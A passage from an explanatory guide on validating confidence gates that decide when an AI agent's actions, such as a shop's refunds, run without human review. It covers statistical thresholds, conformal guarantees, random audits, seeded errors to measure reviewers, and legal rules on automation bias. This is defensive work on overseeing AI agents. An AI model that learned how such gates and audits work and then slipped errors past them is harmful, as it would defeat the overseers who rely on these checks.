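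Researchers often summarise the curve by its average height across all levels of coverage. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) explains that an error made with very high confidence raises this average the most, because it counts at nearly every level. That penalty is sensible, but a gate uses only one level of coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which tests similar gates for image classifiers, also reports the error rates at fixed coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, which are more useful for choosing a threshold.

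The past cases must include some that nobody would have escalated. If outcomes are known only for cases in a review queue, there is no data for the most important part of the curve. This is known as the selective-labels problem. The operator should also draw separate curves for each type of action, each language and each stage of a long task. Lin and colleagues found overconfidence late in long runs that was not visible in the average over all steps.

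### Choosing a threshold and testing it

An operator who picks the lowest threshold that meets an error target on past cases will tend to pick one that met it partly by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured how often this happens. They used language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer, accepted the confident judgments, and passed the rest to a stronger model or left them undecided. In each of 1,000 runs, they set the thresholds on a random sample of 500 labelled cases and tested them on other cases. The table gives the share of runs in which the accepted judgments agreed with people often enough to meet the target.

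| How the threshold was chosen | Summaries, 90% target | Chatbot answers, 85% target |
|---|---|---|
| Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| Lowest threshold at which GPT-4 met the target on the sample | 47.5% | 54.4% |
| Adding a margin for chance | 90.8% | 91.0% |

Thresholds chosen without a margin met the target on new cases about half the time. The last method starts with the strictest threshold and counts the errors among the accepted cases. It then calculates the highest error rate reasonably consistent with that count, and lowers the threshold only while this upper bound stays within the target. It met the target at least 90% of the time, as Jung and colleagues had designed it to.

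Suppose the shop wants to be 95% confident that at most 2% of auto-approved refunds are wrong. At a threshold of 0.95, 400 refunds in its sample are accepted and two of those are errors, which gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the error rate. At 0.90, 450 are accepted and five are errors. The observed error rate is 1.1%, but the upper bound is 2.3%, so the shop should stay at 0.95.

The margin doesn't have to reduce coverage much. Coverage on the summaries was 56% with the margin and 58% without it, though the first figure comes from a chain of three models and the second from GPT-4. A poor-quality confidence score reduces coverage far more. When Jung and colleagues used only the small model Mistral-7B, without a margin, coverage on the summaries was under 6%.

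The operator should then test the chosen threshold on a second sample, preferably from a later month, since a random split of the same month can't show whether the work is changing. All the steps of one task, and all the requests from one customer, belong in the same sample because their errors may be related. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) suggests a useful measure for this test, the average gap between the error rates an operator aimed for and those the chosen thresholds achieved. If the threshold fails, changing it and retesting on the same sample would bring back the problem the second sample was meant to solve.

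### What the statistical guarantees cover

The method in *Trust or Escalate* limits the error rate among accepted cases. Conformal risk control, a related method, limits the average loss on new cases, whatever the quality of the confidence score. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, applied it to an agent that operates a phone. A separate trained model scores the risk of each tap or swipe, and the system carries out the action only if the score is low enough. To set the cut-off, they take *n* past actions with known outcomes and choose the highest risk score for which

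(harmful actions that would be carried out + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ the limit.

With 999 past actions and a limit of 1.5%, the cut-off may let through at most 14 harmful ones. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next action, whose outcome nobody knows yet.

This limit applies to the first part of the whole-system formula, the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out without review. Feng and colleagues also say a 1% limit means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula doesn't guarantee that. If the agent carries out only half of the proposed actions without review, up to 2% of that half could be harmful. An operator therefore has to check which error rate a guarantee covers. Neither method covers the wrong actions that reviewers approve.

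Some error targets can't be met, however good the statistics are. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a formula for the smallest share of cases that any system must hold back. If the agent's overall error rate is μ and the target is α, the share is at least (μ − α)/(1 − α). For the shop, with 5% of actions wrong and a 1% target for auto-approved actions, the minimum is 4%, or about 404 actions a month, and reaching it would require a perfect ranking. With the ranking assumed in the running example, the shop would have to hold back about 1,850 actions, and with a useless score no threshold would meet the target. In Kotte's tests of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the best of three methods could certify only 80 at strict targets.

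All these guarantees assume that new cases are as similar to the old ones as if both had been drawn at random from the same set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its targets in over 90% of runs. Kotte tested larger changes by applying thresholds from one dataset to another where the model's overall error rate was above the target. The thresholds failed in 14 of 16 transfers, and adjusting them step by step after errors didn't help. A monitor given the outcome of every case, including those held back, correctly certified none of the 16, but a shop would rarely have that much information.

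Feng and colleagues try to correct for change by giving more weight to past cases from apps that are now more common. This helps if the mix of apps has changed, but not if an app now works differently.

Guarantees for a single test also don't cover an error rate that someone checks every day. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) compared ten methods on a live stream of questions and counted the runs in which the error rate exceeded its limit at any point. The model failed about 28% of the questions. With limits of 20% and 25%, four of the methods exceeded the limit in all 20 runs, and none of the ten both answered questions and stayed within the limit throughout.

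### Running the gate without effect

In the next stage, the agent proposes actions on live cases and states its confidence in each, but the shop still makes every decision through its existing process. Staff don't see the proposals. The operator records what the gate would have done and compares it with what happened.

This stage provides outcomes for the actions that the gate would have auto-approved. Such outcomes become scarce after release. It also tests the gate on current requests and live data, whereas a replay of past cases may hide problems such as a tracking record that arrives late. But the existing staff make mistakes too, so someone has to investigate cases where they and the gate disagree, and a sample where they agree in case both were wrong.

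The agent's proposals have no effect at this stage, so the operator can't observe what their results would be. If the agent proposes asking a customer for a photograph, for example, nobody learns how the customer would have replied. The operator also can't measure the catch rate unless some reviewers work through a copy of the queue, and those reviewers may be less careful because they know their decisions don't count.

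### Limited release

The operator can next let the gate act on a small share of cases where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. The shop might start with 5% of its refunds, all under $100, and a higher threshold than it plans to use later. If the gate handles 500 refunds a month and approves 400 automatically, staff can check all 400, and should do so before the money is sent if the payment system allows a delay.

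The operator should decide beforehand what results would justify expanding the release, rather than rely on an absence of complaints, since customers who receive money by mistake have little reason to complain. Each expansion also changes the work, so the operator can't assume that earlier results still hold. Larger refunds, for example, may attract more fraud.

### A randomised comparison

Only a comparison can show whether the gate is better than alternatives such as full review, a rule based on the type of action, or a separate checking model. The operator randomly assigns cases to two or more of these systems and compares the share of wrong actions carried out, the share of right actions blocked, and the reviewers' time. The breast-screening trial in Sweden used this design. The people who judge whether an action was right shouldn't know which system handled it.

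Comparing a confidence gate with full review requires many cases because errors are rare. Suppose 2.2% of actions are errors that get past the gate, and 1% are errors that get past full review. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the test needs about 1,700 actions in each group, with every outcome checked. If the rate under full review were 1.7%, it would need about 12,000 in each group.

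Someone who handles both queues may carry habits from one to the other, so it's better to assign reviewers, as well as refunds, to one system or the other. With only five reviewers, however, differences between them could outweigh the difference between the systems, so the shop could have each reviewer work under both systems for several weeks at a time, in random order. A trial of a few days would miss any decline in attention or skill that takes months to appear.

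### Random audits after release

Once the gate is running, the operator needs to audit a random sample of auto-approved actions to estimate how many are silent errors. If the shop checks 300 of its 9,000 auto-approved actions each month, it should find about five errors, because one in 60 is wrong. That gives an estimated error rate of 1.7%, but the operator can only say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3.5%. A rate of 3.5% would mean over 300 silent errors a month, about twice the actual 150.

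If the audit finds no errors in *n* checks, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. This is because, with a true error rate of *p*, the chance that all *n* checks come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 clean checks give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. In the running example, the chance of 300 clean checks is less than 1%.

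These figures assume the auditors find every error. If they find only 80%, they will catch about four instead of five, and the shop will estimate 120 silent errors instead of 150. Auditors are as prone to automation bias as reviewers, and they know the agent was confident about every case they check. They should decide each case from the original records before seeing what the agent did.

The audit can also detect silent drift. The carrier's switch to collection points raised silent errors from 150 to 600 a month, so the shop would find about 20 in its 300 checks instead of five. If it investigates whenever it finds 11 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 1% of normal months and miss a change of this size about 1% of the time.

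### Combining audited and escalated cases

To estimate total errors, the operator has to weight each checked case by the number of cases it represents, because staff check a much larger share of some groups than of others. In the audit, staff check one in 30 auto-approved actions, so each error they find there counts as 30.

Reviewers approve 720 of the 1,000 escalated actions, including 70 wrong ones. Suppose a second person rechecks 144 of these approvals, or one in five, and finds 14 errors.

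| Group | Actions | Checked | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approved | 9,000 | 300 | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Approved by reviewers | 720 | 144 | 14 | 5 | 70 |

The estimated total is 220 errors, or 2.2% of all 10,000 actions. Without weights, the shop would divide 19 errors by 444 checks and overstate the rate as 4.3%, nearly twice the weighted estimate.

The estimate is still rough, with a 95% range of about 90 to 350 wrong actions. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the audit of auto-approved actions, so an extra hour of checking is more useful there than in the review queue. Pooling several months of data narrows the range, but only if the work hasn't changed during those months.

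### Rare and severe errors

A random audit is likely to miss errors that are rare but very harmful. Suppose 90 of the 9,000 auto-approved actions change the bank account that receives a refund, and nine of those changes are wrong. A random sample of 300 actions would include about three account changes and have roughly a 74% chance of including none of the wrong ones. The shop should check all 90 account changes, count each once, and sample the other 8,910 actions separately.

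*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) raises the same problem for statistical guarantees on the tool calls of AI agents. A tool call has several fields, such as a recipient, an amount and a message. The average error across all fields can stay within its limit even when the error in the recipient or account field is too high. The paper proposes a separate limit for each kind of field, so that low error in many harmless fields can't hide failures in a dangerous one. Each limit then needs its own labelled cases, which are scarce for rare fields.

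For the most serious actions, even checking every one may not provide enough evidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one account deletion in 10,000 is wrong, the shop would need to check about 30,000 deletions and find no errors. That is three times the number of actions of all kinds that the agent takes in a month. Until the shop has that evidence, it should send every deletion to a person, however confident the agent is. Invented test cases can reveal weaknesses in how the agent handles deletions, but they can't establish how often it makes errors in real work.

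### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

Airports have long used seeded errors to test baggage screeners. Threat image projection inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a test. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted a threat into 2.9% of the bag images.

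The study found that comparing individual screeners takes many tests. Reliability here is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 tests per screener. Reaching 0.8, the minimum the study recommends when scores have consequences for staff, took 214.

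Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on inserted images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the inserted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the inserted ones. A catch rate from seeded errors may therefore help detect a decline in reviewers' performance but overestimate how many real errors they catch.

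If the shop adds 30 seeded errors to its queue each month and reviewers stop 24, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% range of 61% to 92%. After a year at the same rate, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%. With five reviewers, each sees only six seeded errors a month and would need almost two years to reach 125. The shop can evaluate the team this way, but it shouldn't rank or punish individuals based on a few months of results.

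Seeded errors carry several risks:

- Reviewers may recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe inserted items that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. In a refund queue, an invented customer with no order history would stand out in the same way. Copies of real errors from past audits, with the names and dates changed, are harder to spot.
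- They may become too familiar or too easy. The airport's average score rose over the four years, which could reflect better skills or repeated images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy ones when the average approaches 90%.
- Reviewers may relax after finding one. A screener who learns that a bag contains no test image may assume that it's safe, although it could still contain a real weapon.
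- A seeded error could take effect. The payment system has to block it even if the reviewer approves it, and the operator has to keep it out of customer records and training data.

The operator also needs to seed correct cases to measure how often reviewers block them. The airport's system couldn't measure false alarms properly, so Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether a high score came from a better ability to tell the cases apart or a greater readiness to press the button.

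Seeded errors in the queue test only the reviewers. To test the whole system, the shop can copy the covert tests by having a colleague pose as a customer and claim that a delivered parcel never came. If the agent is confident enough to grant the refund without review, the test has revealed a silent error.

### When to validate again

Any change that could affect the agent's errors, its confidence or the reviewers' catch rate requires new evidence, but not always for every stage.

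| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a new way of calculating confidence | Everything from the past cases onwards |
| New prompt, tool or data source | Past cases, a period without effect, and a limited release |
| New type of action, language or group of customers | All stages for the new work, with its own threshold |
| New refund policy | Past cases with outcomes relabelled under the new policy, then extra audits |
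| Different threshold | A test on fresh cases, then a new measurement of the catch rate |
| New display, more work per reviewer, or new staff | Seeded errors and rechecks of approved cases |

Operators should run the full validation sequence on a new model even if it is more accurate than the old one, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that escalation behaviour varies from model to model. Operators should also keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

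### When to close the gate

The operator should decide in advance which results will close the gate, because a shop that depends on automation will be tempted to explain bad results away. Suppose the shop wants errors that take effect to make up at most 3% of actions. If silent errors account for 1.5% of actions and errors in the review queue for another 3.5%, reviewers must stop at least 57% of the queued errors, since 0.015 + 0.035 × (1 − 0.57) is about 0.03. If reviewers catch a smaller share of seeded errors, and a second sample confirms it, the gate should close even if the agent hasn't changed.

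The shop should also close the gate if a monthly audit finds 11 or more errors that staff can't explain and fix, or if the gate approves even one error of a kind the shop had ruled out, such as a refund to a stranger's account. The gate should also close if the audits stop, because the shop would no longer know its silent-error rate, and an old estimate becomes less reliable every month.

Closing the gate means no action takes effect without approval. But the shop's reviewers handle 1,000 cases a month and can't review 10,000 with the same care. The operator needs a plan, such as delaying refunds, closing the gate for only the affected type of action, or returning to the process the agent replaced, and staff should practise it before they need it.

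### Legal requirements on automation bias

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to these dates, according to the law firm Cooley.

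A refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants could. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to match their risk, context and autonomy, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for uses such as policing and border control.

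The article sets no minimum catch rate and prescribes no test of reviewers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of it will be hard to enforce. The experiments on reviewers support the first point. Doctors who had taken a course on judging AI output still followed wrong advice, so an operator could inform every reviewer about automation bias and still have a low catch rate.

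The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discusses automation bias in its nonbinding guidance on software that advises health professionals. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the 6 January 2026 revision, which replaced a 2022 version. The current text, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), followed on 29 January. It explains when software isn't regulated as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

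The FDA says automation bias can cause errors of both commission and omission. It considers the bias worse in urgent situations, because people have too little time to weigh other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the condition. For other software, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, data and validation results, and a notice of any missing patient information. It also warns against overloading the reader.

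Software intended to replace a professional's judgment doesn't qualify for the exemption either, so a medical agent that carried out its most confident treatment decisions without a clinician would probably count as a device. The FDA says developers of software that only makes recommendations may need usability testing to show that professionals can review the recommendations independently, but it doesn't specify how many wrong recommendations professionals should catch.
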